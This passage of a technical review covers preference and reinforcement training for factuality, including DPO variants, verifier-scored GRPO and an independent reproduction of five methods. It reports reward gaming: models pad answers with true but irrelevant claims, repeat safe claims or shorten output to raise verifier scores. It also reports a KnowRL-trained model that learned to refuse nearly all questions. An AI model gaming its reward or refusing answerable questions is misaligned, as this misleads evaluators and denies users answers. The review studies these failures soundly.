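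### What anchoring terms do

An anchoring term adds a reward for the chosen response's own probability, whatever happens to the rejected one. The simplest version adds −λ log π(c|x) to the loss, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response with a strength λ. Yang and colleagues used a version that compares the response with its starting point:

Anchor = −log σ(β log [π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)])

This anchor term grows when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model repeated itself endlessly in 6.7% of AMBER descriptions, compared with 0.6% with it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, removing the term raised the rate from 0.8% to 4.6%. The share of descriptions with a hallucination rose much less, from 11.6% to 13.2% for the smaller model and from 12.8% to 13.5% for the larger one. The anchor therefore mainly prevented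 broken output. It was not enough by itself, because removing the separate term that makes the model attend to the image raised repetition to over 15% even with the anchor in place.

Anchoring can matter more when the two responses in a pair are nearly identical. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract labelled facts from patients' messages, using pairs that differed in only a few labels or phrases. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary DPO lowered the average F1 score from 77.9 to 72.7, while DPO with an anchor raised it to 78.8.

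The paper describes the anchor as acting only on tokens in which the model has low confidence. But the printed formula applies it whenever a token's log-probability is below 0.66, which is always true because log-probabilities are never above zero. If the code follows the formula, the anchor acts on every token.

Anchoring is risky in factuality training because it raises the chosen response's probability whether or not that response is true, including in pairs where both responses are false. In Lin's unfiltered set, 59% of the chosen responses were wrong, and an anchor would have reinforced all of them. It therefore makes sense to filter pairs by whether the chosen response is true before adding an anchor. Filtering may also partly replace the anchor. In the refusal experiment, a fine-tuning term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering by CHES score raised refusals more.

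Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO doesn't reliably keep their probability from falling. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), it still dropped once DPO began. Ren and Sutherland instead fine-tuned on both responses first, so that the rejected one was no longer unlikely when DPO lowered its probability. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69% of comparisons with those of the usual method when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60% when Claude was. Using this approach for factuality would mean first training the model on false statements, and later training might not fully remove them.

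### Correcting the loss for reversed labels

Noise-robust DPO keeps every pair and tries to cancel the effect of reversed labels on average. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known probability ε of being reversed, and that ε is below one half. If L(c, r) is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as labelled and L(r, c) is the loss with the labels swapped, the new loss is

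Loss = [(1 − ε) L(c, r) − ε L(r, c)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose c really is better. With probability 1 − ε, the developer sees the correct order and uses the formula as written. With probability ε, the developer sees the reverse order, so c and r swap places in the formula. In the average of the two cases, L(r, c) has the coefficient −ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε) = 0, and L(c, r) has the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1. The average is therefore the loss that correct labels would have given.

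The corrected loss replaces the usual factor σ(−βΔ) with σ(−βΔ) + ε/(1 − 2ε). The table shows the effect with ε = 0.1, β = 0.1 and a model that already favours the truth by Δ = 20. Positive numbers mean the loss pushes the model towards the truth, and all the numbers leave out the common factor β.

| Loss | Correct pair | Reversed pair | Average, 10% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.119 | −0.881 | 0.019 |
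| Noise-robust DPO | 0.244 | −1.006 | 0.119 |

Reversed labels cancel out most of ordinary DPO's average step. The corrected loss restores that average to 0.119, exactly what ordinary DPO would give with clean labels. But it does this by taking larger steps on every pair, including larger steps in the wrong direction on the reversed pairs, so the individual steps are noisier.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved, for a simplified class of models, that the method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, or about 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The extra term also keeps each pair's factor above ε/(1 − 2ε), however well the model has learned the pair, so the loss can keep falling without limit as Δ grows. The proof avoids this by assuming that the model's parameters stay within fixed bounds. In practice, developers would need to limit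 training in some other way, such as by stopping early.

Their experiment on film reviews shows the benefit under ideal conditions. They reversed 40% of the labels at random and trained GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews. With ordinary DPO, the average reward was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 1,000. With the corrected loss, it was 0.99 throughout, the same as ordinary DPO with clean labels. The spreads they report measure variation among generated reviews, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs with different seeds. A verifier's errors are unlikely to be this random. If it makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, one value of ε will correct too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones.

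### What uneven weights cost

Weights can add noise even when every label is right, because a few heavily weighted pairs dominate the average. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted pairs whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average, assuming the pairs are independent and similarly noisy. Suppose ten pairs have weight 1 and ninety have weight 0.1. The weights sum to 19 and their squares sum to 10.9, so the effective size is 19²/10.9, or about 33. The random error in the average update is therefore about 1.7 times that of a hundred equally weighted pairs. Dropping the ninety low-weight pairs would reduce the effective size to ten, so downweighting preserves more of it than filtering does.

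Milder weights reduce the effective sample size only slightly. If all weights lie between 0.5 and 1, as in Yu and colleagues' tie-based scheme, 100 pairs are always equivalent to at least about 89 equally weighted pairs. A hard filter that keeps 30% of the pairs cuts the effective size to 30. That can still be worthwhile if the dropped pairs mostly had wrong labels, since those labels also added noise.

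These two effects work against each other, so filtering does not necessarily make repeated runs more alike, and in Lin's experiments it did not. Across three seeds with Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of accuracy on unseen questions was 0.6 points without the filter and 0.8 with it. On the training questions, it was 1.3 points without the filter and 2.3 with it.

Other studies found slightly smaller spreads across runs. In Lu and colleagues' study, selecting and weighting pairs reduced the standard deviation by 0.1 or 0.2 points in all six comparisons with random pairs. Fodeh and colleagues report a larger drop for their 1.5-billion-parameter model on one of three measures, from 2.71 points after fine-tuning to 0.26 with their full method. But ordinary DPO reduced it to 0.63, and on another measure ordinary DPO varied less than the full method. With three to five runs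 each, none of these differences is reliable.

### Why developers normalise weights within a batch

Weights also change the size of each training step. Suppose the weights in one batch of four pairs sum to 3.6 and those in the next sum to 0.8. If the developer multiplies each loss by its weight and divides by four, the first batch counts 4.5 times as much as the second, as if the learning rate had dropped for the second step. A low average weight would also slow the whole run, so a comparison with unweighted DPO would partly reflect the difference in effective learning rate.

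The usual solution is to divide by the sum of the weights in the batch, as in Lin's confidence weighting. Fodeh and colleagues do the same. Lu and colleagues divide by the average weight in the batch, which has the same effect.

Normalising makes each pair's weight depend on the other pairs in its batch. A pair with weight 0.1 supplies 3% of the update alongside three pairs of weight 1, but 25% alongside three others of weight 0.1. With one pair per batch, every weight becomes 1 and the weighting has no effect. Larger batches reduce the problem. Dividing by the average weight of the whole dataset instead keeps the typical step the same size while still letting a batch of doubtful pairs count for less.

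## How does this compare with using the verifier's score as a reward?

The methods described so far turn the verifier's scores into a dataset and then train on it. Developers can instead use the scores directly in reinforcement learning. The studies in this section mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it, which repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes several responses to a prompt.
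2. The verifier scores each response, and the score serves as its reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The result is the response's advantage.
4. An update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits the size of each step, and most versions also penalise drifting from the reference model.

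If four responses score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, their average is 0.6 and their advantages are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.4. If all four had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would have no effect. With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO therefore applies the mixed-prompt rule automatically.

Many versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes information about how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 then give the same advantages as scores of 0.78, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82, even though the small differences in the second group may be only verifier noise.

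### Cost, freshness and exposure to errors

Live scoring needs a fast verifier, because each update has to wait for the scores. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut VeriScore's time per response from about two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. Their verifier used 32 H100 GPUs and GRPO used another 40, while their DPO run used 16. They scored four responses per prompt for GRPO and ten to build the DPO pairs, so GRPO did not need more checks. But a developer can score the DPO data in advance and reuse the scores to try other thresholds or weights, whereas every new GRPO run needs new scores.

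Live training has the advantage of always using fresh data. A fixed set of pairs contains the mistakes the model made when it wrote them, and some of those mistakes soon become rare. Pushing down responses that are already unlikely also risks the squeezing effect. Drawing new samples every round, as FactAlign does, is a compromise.

Live training is more exposed to systematic verifier errors than training on a fixed dataset, where an error affects a limited number of pairs and the developer can look for it before training. During live training, the model can come across a kind of response that the verifier overrates, receive a high reward for it and produce more of it. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well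 because VeriScore does not check relevance.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

To prevent such answers, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues combined three terms:

Reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB

S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

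- **Precision:** S/(T + 1) is factual precision, with 1 added so that the formula never divides by zero. As Amatya and colleagues point out, this also favours longer answers at the same precision. One correct claim earns 0.5, while fifty correct claims earn 0.98.
- **Detail:** The logarithm rewards supported claims, because the easiest way to be precise is to say little. Each further claim adds less than the one before.
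- **Relevance:** μB rewards answers that are useful as a whole, so padding an answer with unrelated facts should pay less.

The team first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most precise responses, then applied either DPO or GRPO. For DPO, they paired the two responses to each prompt with the widest gap in precision and kept pairs with a gap above 0.1. They also required the two lengths to be within 10% of each other, because the more precise response tends to be shorter. This left 3,700 pairs. The table gives averages over six sets of fact-seeking prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than the original model's.

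| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
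| All three terms (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The paper's main model was trained with a reward for precision and relevance, without the detail term. Its precision is only 0.3 points higher than DPO's, but its win rate is 16.6 points higher. Live training does not account for the whole win-rate gap, because the team chose the DPO pairs for precision alone. When the reward also covered only precision, GRPO's win rate was 5.7 points higher than DPO's. Adding the relevance term contributed the other 10.9 points. A developer could also screen DPO pairs for relevance, much as FLAME screens pairs for instruction following.

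The reward for precision and detail produced the model with the best factuality scores but the lowest win rate. A developer who looked only at VeriScore would have picked that model. The relevance term does not fully solve this problem, since Amatya and colleagues found that true but irrelevant claims could still raise the reward. The paper's evaluation also relies on VeriScore, though with different underlying models from those used in training, and no people checked the results.

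### Credit only when nothing is contradicted

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. A response earned 1 if the verifier found no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They collected up to ten web pages for each prompt before training. During training, a search picked the most relevant passages from these pages, and Qwen3-32B checked the whole response against them in one pass. Not checking each claim separately made training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

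VeriScore gives no credit to claims that the search results leave undecided, while the binary reward does not penalize them. Not penalizing these claims protects true but little-known facts, but also invented details that no document mentions.

The DPO baseline used eight responses per prompt, scored with VeriScore. Among responses whose lengths differed by less than 10%, the two with the largest factuality gap formed each pair. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The long answers were biographies and other descriptions, and the short questions allowed the model to say it did not know.

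| Training | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval score | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Live VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Live binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Both live rewards reduced hallucination far more than DPO did. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute DPO's small gain to its fixed data, in which even the preferred responses contain errors. But the DPO pairs came from a gap rule that set no minimum score for the chosen response, and that kind of rule did badly in Lin's experiments. A stricter filter might have narrowed the difference.

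The binary reward had little effect on other skills. Scores in mathematics and coding stayed the same or rose slightly, while IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, dropped from 87.2 to 85.2. The VeriScore reward caused a large drop on AlpacaEval, which the researchers attribute to irrelevant facts and safe generalities. The team stopped training if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%, so these tests partly determined which model they reported.

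Much of the gain came from the model making fewer claims. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about often obscure subjects, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the reported figures imply that correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%.

Reducing the reward to zero for a single error also encourages very short answers, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model has to counteract this. In one test, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented them. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001, so developers may have to tune the value for each model.

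Combining a whole-response check with no partial credit worked best, and neither was enough alone. With a binary reward that gave 1 to responses with a VeriScore of at least 0.5, the model still learned to exploit the verifier's sensitivity to style. Rating the whole response from 0 to 10 also failed.

Gains this large did not appear when other researchers used both rewards as baselines in *Only Say What You Know*. With Qwen3-8B, precision was 60.2% before training, 60.3% with the VeriScore reward and 62.7% with the binary one. With Llama-3.1-8B, precision stayed at about 63% with either reward while the recall score rose from 68% to 81%, so the model gave more correct facts but was no more accurate. Because these runs were baselines for a competing method, they may have received less tuning. Amatya and colleagues found that live and fixed-data training perform similarly on a common benchmark.

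### Weighting errors by how hard they are to spot

Rewards can carry weights, as preference pairs can. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to image questions where people tend to miss the hallucination. Five volunteers judged each item within 20 seconds. The researchers called a hallucination obvious if at least 80% of the volunteers caught it, and elusive if at most 40% did, or if 60% did but the median response took over 12 seconds. For example, most people noticed that a cloudy sky was not "cloudless", but few rejected the claim that a boat was wooden.

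Their method, DAPO-V, builds on DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong one earns −k(1 − a), where a is the share of volunteers who judged the item correctly and k sets the strength of the penalty. After the algorithm subtracts the group's average, this is the same as multiplying the ordinary advantage by

w = 1 + k(1 − a)

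With k = 1, a question that only 20% of people judged correctly gets a weight of 1.8, while one that everybody judged correctly gets 1. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the weight, so DAPO-V leaves that step out.

The method adjusts the strength k during training, raising it when the model's error rate, weighted by 1 − a, is above a set budget and lowering it when the rate is below. It measures the rate before dropping any prompts, because the remaining prompts are not representative. The table compares this with keeping k constant, using the better of 0.5 and 1 for each model and column.

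| Model | Elusive items: DAPO | Best fixed weight | DAPO-V | All items: DAPO | Best fixed weight | DAPO-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44.5% | 50.7% | 54.2% | 70.0% | 73.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.9% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 78.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 56.8% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 79.0% |

DAPO-V raised accuracy on elusive items by 5.8 to 9.7 points over DAPO, but by only 1.3 to 4.1 points over the best fixed weight. The test set contains only some of the dataset's 715 elusive items, so the smallest gain amounts to fewer than ten questions. For both Qwen models, a fixed weight gave higher accuracy than DAPO-V over all items. On a standard caption test, DAPO-V and DAPO scored within 0.6 points of each other for every model.

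The errors that remained after DAPO-V were also easier to notice. Pang and colleagues collected 100 hallucinated sentences from each version of the LLaVA model and showed them to ten people who did not know which version had written them. The participants caught 70.0% of the original model's errors, 60.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning (DAPO) and 77.2% after reinforcement learning with the weighting (DAPO-V). The models were prompted to make bold guesses about unclear details, so these rates may differ for normal descriptions.

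DAPO-V depends on reference answers that people have reviewed, and it uses an automated judge only when a response does not match the reference exactly. Its weights also need human judgments for each question. A developer with both could apply the same weights to DPO pairs, although Pang and colleagues did not test this.

### How refusals can take over

If a reward gives credit for admitting ignorance, the model may learn to refuse nearly everything. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained models that reason before they answer. The reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It also adds 1 point for the correct format or −1 for a wrong one, plus the share of facts in the reasoning that a verifier finds support for.

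On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, training reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model gave about five correct answers both before and after training, so the whole improvement on this test came from refusing more often. When the researchers changed the reward for refusing to −1, refusals rose at first, but then the model went back to guessing.

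Amatya and colleagues calculated when refusing earns more reward than attempting an answer. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. A refusal earns 1, so refusing is better when p is below two thirds. On SimpleQA the model is right less than 2% of the time, so this part of the reward favors refusing almost every question.

When they reran KnowRL, most runs ended that way. The published code sets a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the value in the paper. The paper's method also starts with supervised training on examples, followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the model refused during training.

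| Supervised stage | Learning rate | First fifth of training | Third fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.00001 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No | 0.00001 | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| Yes | 0.0001 | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |
| No | 0.0001 | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Only the run with both the supervised stage and the lower learning rate avoided the collapse. The supervised stage probably helps by making refusals rare, since GRPO can reinforce only responses that the model produces. The model in the stable run did not learn when to refuse, though, because it hardly ever refused. The released configuration also trains a smaller set of added parameters, so the learning rate may not be the only cause.

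The model that Ren and colleagues released also refuses often. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 SimpleQA questions and found that it declined 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the model it was trained from. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the metric excludes refusals.

The binary reward gives an even stronger incentive to refuse. A refusal contradicts nothing and earns the full reward of 1, so no attempt can have a higher expected reward. In that study, early stopping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model kept the model answering.

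A collapse into refusals is also hard to reverse. Once every response in a group is a refusal, they all earn nearly the same reward, so the advantages are close to zero and little besides the drift penalty pulls the model back. Refusals can also win comparisons in a fixed set of pairs, because they contain no false claims. But the set doesn't gain refusals during training, and the developer can count them beforehand and remove the excess.

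## Do models trained on verified pairs hallucinate less?

Nearly every gain described so far was reported by the team that designed the method, which also chose the model, prompts and verifier. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods. They first rebuilt each method in its original set-up, using the released code, data and models where available. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each method and compared the results on the same prompts, using one judge for short answers and one claim verifier, VeriScore, for long ones.

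Only two of the five methods, FLAME and FactAlign, learn from stored preference data. The other three use rewards computed during training. They are KnowRL, the VeriScore-based method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (called FactGRPO in the reproduction), and FAITH (Dong et al., 2026). FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, adds that estimate to the prompt, and adjusts the reward to match.

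### Rebuilding the original experiments

None of the five methods reproduced in full. For FLAME, Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-2 70B in four versions. The table gives the share of claims in each version's biographies that the checker found support for.

| Training | Original paper | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.7% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then ordinary DPO | 42.3% | 51.6% |
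| Factuality-aware fine-tuning | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Factuality-aware fine-tuning, then factuality-aware DPO (FLAME) | 47.9% | 54.2% |

FLAME again outperformed ordinary DPO, although its advantage shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. But in both columns, FLAME's DPO stage left the model slightly less accurate than fine-tuning alone, possibly because FLAME mixes verified pairs with ordinary ones.

A reproduction did not support the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness. In the original paper, FLAME's answers won 51.2% of comparisons with those from ordinary DPO, but in the reproduction they won only 37.7%. The reproduction team had to replace the reward models, which were never public, and the judge, which had been retired. These changes may explain part of the difference.

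FactAlign's released model made fewer unsupported claims than the Llama-3-8B model it started from. On 190 prompts, unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. The total number of claims hardly changed, so the improvement did not come simply from making fewer claims. This is the clearest sign in the reproduction that training on a verifier's labels can reduce hallucination.

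Retraining FactAlign from scratch with Gemma-2B lowered F1@100 from 42.8% to 40.1% over three rounds, whereas the original paper reported a rise of 24.8 points. The retraining left out the general preference data that FactAlign normally mixes in. The original paper also found no gain without that data, so the verifier's labels alone do not seem to be enough.

The live-reward methods did no better. FactGRPO, trained for about a tenth of the original steps, raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on other fact-seeking instructions, compared with published gains of about 20 points. FAITH gained 0.33 points on average, against 1.20 for the comparable version in its own paper. KnowRL avoided the collapse into refusals described in the previous section, but only with one combination of settings.

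### Five methods on one model

The common benchmark had 495 biography prompts, 253 other fact-seeking instructions, 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions. GPT-4o graded the short answers.

| Training | Supported claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Precision, other instructions | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
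| None | 12.0 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 10.1% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% |

No method substantially beat the model without factuality training. Amatya and colleagues found two statistically significant improvements in long answers, both on biographies after they removed irrelevant claims. One was in FAITH's precision, which was 37.2%, compared with 28.3% without factuality training. But FAITH was trained on short reference answers, and its biographies averaged three words.

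The other was FactGRPO's combined score for precision and recall, 0.342 compared with 0.325. The recall part depends on K, the number of supported claims an answer needs for full marks. The gain was significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23.

FLAME and FactAlign, the two methods that use preference data, had precision within about two points of the untrained model's. FLAME made fewer unsupported claims per biography (12.9, down from 15.6) but also fewer supported ones, so the proportion of supported claims hardly changed. Its recall fell significantly on both sets of long answers, and FactAlign's fell on the instructions that did not ask for biographies.

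FLAME's DPO stage raised precision only slightly, from 33.4% to 33.8% on biographies and from 59.4% to 62.1% on the other instructions. Neither change was significant. FactAlign has no fine-tuning stage of its own, so its rows in the table show the effect of preference training alone.

The team also scored every model's answers with each method's reward. Per thousand words, FLAME's answers scored lower on FLAME's own reward than the untrained model's answers did, so the training failed even by its own measure, however good the verifier was. FactAlign's answers scored slightly higher on FactAlign's reward but did no better on the benchmark, which suggests that the reward and the benchmark measure different things.

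The test showed no significant gains, but it was large enough to detect KnowRL's loss of seven points of precision on biographies, so it would probably have detected gains as large as the best published ones. The choice of evidence still matters, because FactGRPO was significantly better than the untrained model when the verifier checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results.

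The comparison also has limits that make it less damaging to the methods than it first appears:

- It covers one base model, with one training run per method.
- Each method trained only a small set of added parameters (a LoRA adapter), and some had much smaller training budgets than in their original papers.
- FLAME is meant to fine-tune a model on its own answers, but here it used answers from Llama-2 70B.
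- It leaves out most of the filtering and weighting schemes of 2025 and 2026, including F-DPO, VERI-DPO and TUR-DPO, and all work on images.

The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the published gains of FLAME and FactAlign do not carry over easily to a new model and verifier. It is much weaker evidence about whether a well-filtered set of pairs can reduce hallucination.

### How scores rise without better answers

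A model can score well by adding true claims that do not answer the question. For each method that produced long biographies, about two fifths of the biographies contained at least one such claim. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him, then added that garden designers consider climate and soil type. This response received 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward.

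Irrelevant claims inflated precision even in the untrained model. When Amatya and colleagues removed them, its precision fell by 7 points on biographies and 13 on the other instructions. Across all the models that wrote at length, the drops ranged from 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the other instructions. The correction also changed the ranking on the other instructions, where FactGRPO went from the highest precision of all the models to the joint lowest among those that wrote at length.

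These falls are upper limits, because the language model that removed irrelevant claims often removed relevant ones too. On claims where both human annotators agreed, it was correct for 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Repetition can also inflate a score. In one biography, VeriScore twice counted the statement that the subject was a community leader. *Core* (2024) had already suggested that a model could raise its precision by stating the obvious or repeating its safest claims.

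A model can also score well by saying less, and the best measurements of this come from image models. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) examined four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other teams had trained on preference pairs, including CHAIR-DPO, whose filter removes tied pairs. All four invented fewer objects than the original model, but they also named fewer of the objects that were present.

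To measure how much of the improvement came from shorter captions, Lee shortened the original model's captions too. Lee added a constant to the model's score for the token that ends a caption, which made captions end earlier, and raised the constant until the original model named the same share of real objects as the trained one. Lee then compared how often each model named objects that weren't in the image. The table gives the results for 500 images.

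| Model | Object mentions that were invented | Real objects named | Words per caption | Invented mentions when the original model stops early, at equal coverage | Share of the improvement that stopping early reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 7.6% | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 6.3% | 77% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 6.8% | 86% |
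| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 10.6% | too uncertain to estimate |

CHAIR-DPO's total improvement was 10.5 points, from 14.4% to 3.9%. Ending captions early achieved about 8.1 of those points without any training, partly because invented objects tend to appear late in a caption. The remaining 2.4 points are a nontrivial improvement at equal coverage, since 3.9% is more than a third lower than the 6.3% reached by ending captions early. On a second set of 500 images, ending captions early reproduced 58% to 74% of the improvement for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, and all three kept a significant advantage.

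RLAIF-V's captions were longer than the original model's but named an average of 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2, so caption length would not have revealed the loss of coverage. When Lee matched captions by word count instead of coverage, early stopping reproduced at most 22% of the improvement for the same three models. Forcing these models to write more did not bring back the missing objects, because at least 94% of the added mentions repeated objects already in the caption.

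Lee also combined precision and coverage into one score, and none of the four models improved significantly on it. The study covers only one base model and one prompt, but similar trade-offs appear elsewhere. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) found that methods applied while a model generates its answer often reduce hallucination but also make the answer less informative. Khayatan and colleagues found that one way of building description pairs shortened captions by more than 70%, while two other ways kept them close to their original length.

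Refusals raise scores that count only attempted questions. On SimpleQA, FLAME's accuracy on attempted questions was 21.5%, up from 18.1% for the untrained model. Out of 1,000 questions, it gave 32 correct answers instead of 34, and about 117 wrong ones instead of 154. A user who wants fewer false statements may prefer the trained model, but its higher accuracy did not come from added knowledge. The model already declined 86.0% of the questions before DPO, so the preference pairs did not cause the change.

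### When the same verifier trains and tests

Using the same verifier for training and evaluation can exaggerate an improvement, even if answers stay just as long and relevant. Suppose 20 of every 100 claims are false, and the verifier can detect only 10 of them. Training on its labels removes 8 of the detectable errors and none of the others. The measured error rate falls from 10% to 2%, an 80% reduction, but the true rate falls only from 20% to 12%, a 40% reduction. If the model also starts making more of the errors that the verifier misses, the true rate may not fall at all.

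VERI-DPO's results are similar. Hallucinations fell by 82% as measured by the verifier that selected the training pairs, but by 45% as measured by GPT-4o. On the newer records, Liu and colleagues found that the rate measured by the selecting verifier fell from 1.94% to 0.93%, while the rate measured by GPT-4o fell by less than a tenth.

FLAME and FactAlign may have had the same advantage. Their original tests used the same kinds of factuality score that had labelled their training data, whereas the common benchmark used VeriScore. That may be one reason the gains disappeared, although the base model and training budget also changed. F-DPO runs the same risk because it used GPT-4o-mini as both labeller and judge, and Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and model may fail in the same ways.

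Abas and colleagues tried to test for circularity in TUR-DPO. Their verifier had two jobs: it checked candidate answers while they built the preference pairs, then estimated the correctness of each claim so they could weight the pairs. They ran two controls:

1. They built the pairs without the verifier and let a language-model judge choose them. The pairs became noisier, but TUR-DPO kept its relative advantage.
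2. They kept the verifier for building pairs but used an independent one, with a different model and data, during training. The model's confidence became slightly less well calibrated, which a standard correction fixed, and the other trends stayed the same.

These controls are useful, but the paper describes their results only in words. They also address circularity within training, but not between training and testing. The team used a judge's preferences to help choose which saved version of the model to report, so those preferences could also affect the result.

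Human evaluation is a better check on the final model. On five of the six tasks, TUR-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO was nearly the same in human and automated evaluation. On the sixth, open-domain factual questions, the advantage was 3.3 points in the automated evaluation and 0.7 in the human one. With 200 examples per task, 0.7 points is one or two answers, so the human sample can't confirm or rule out the larger gain.

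### How the large reported gains hold up

F-DPO, VERI-DPO, CHAIR-DPO and TUR-DPO each report at least one stricter test, which either depends less on the training signal or controls for the model saying less. These tests also show an improvement, but the gain is smaller for VERI-DPO when GPT-4o is the judge, for CHAIR-DPO at equal coverage, and for TUR-DPO when people score its answers to open questions. F-DPO's stricter test is TruthfulQA, which measures something different from its hallucination rate, so it does not show how much of the gain would remain under another judge.

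These gains do not necessarily conflict with the common benchmark. VERI-DPO and CHAIR-DPO train and test models on the same kind of task, where the input includes the evidence, such as a medical record or a picture. FLAME and FactAlign require a model to answer from memory, and a preference pair can do little for a fact that the model never learned. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it would not account for F-DPO's gains, which also come from questions answered from memory.

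### What a convincing test would report

The ways of inflating a score described above suggest what a developer should ask for before accepting that a model hallucinates less:

- The number of supported and unsupported claims per answer, without irrelevant or repeated ones. A percentage alone can hide an answer three words long.
- Correct, wrong and declined answers as shares of all questions, not just of those the model attempted.
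- Content coverage, ideally with a comparison like Lee's, in which the untrained model covers equally little.
- Scores from a verifier that played no part in choosing the pairs or the final model. It should use a different underlying model and preferably different evidence.
- Several training runs for each condition, including runs on randomly chosen pairs, to separate the verifier's contribution from the effect of DPO itself.
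- A sample of answers that people have checked without knowing which model wrote them.

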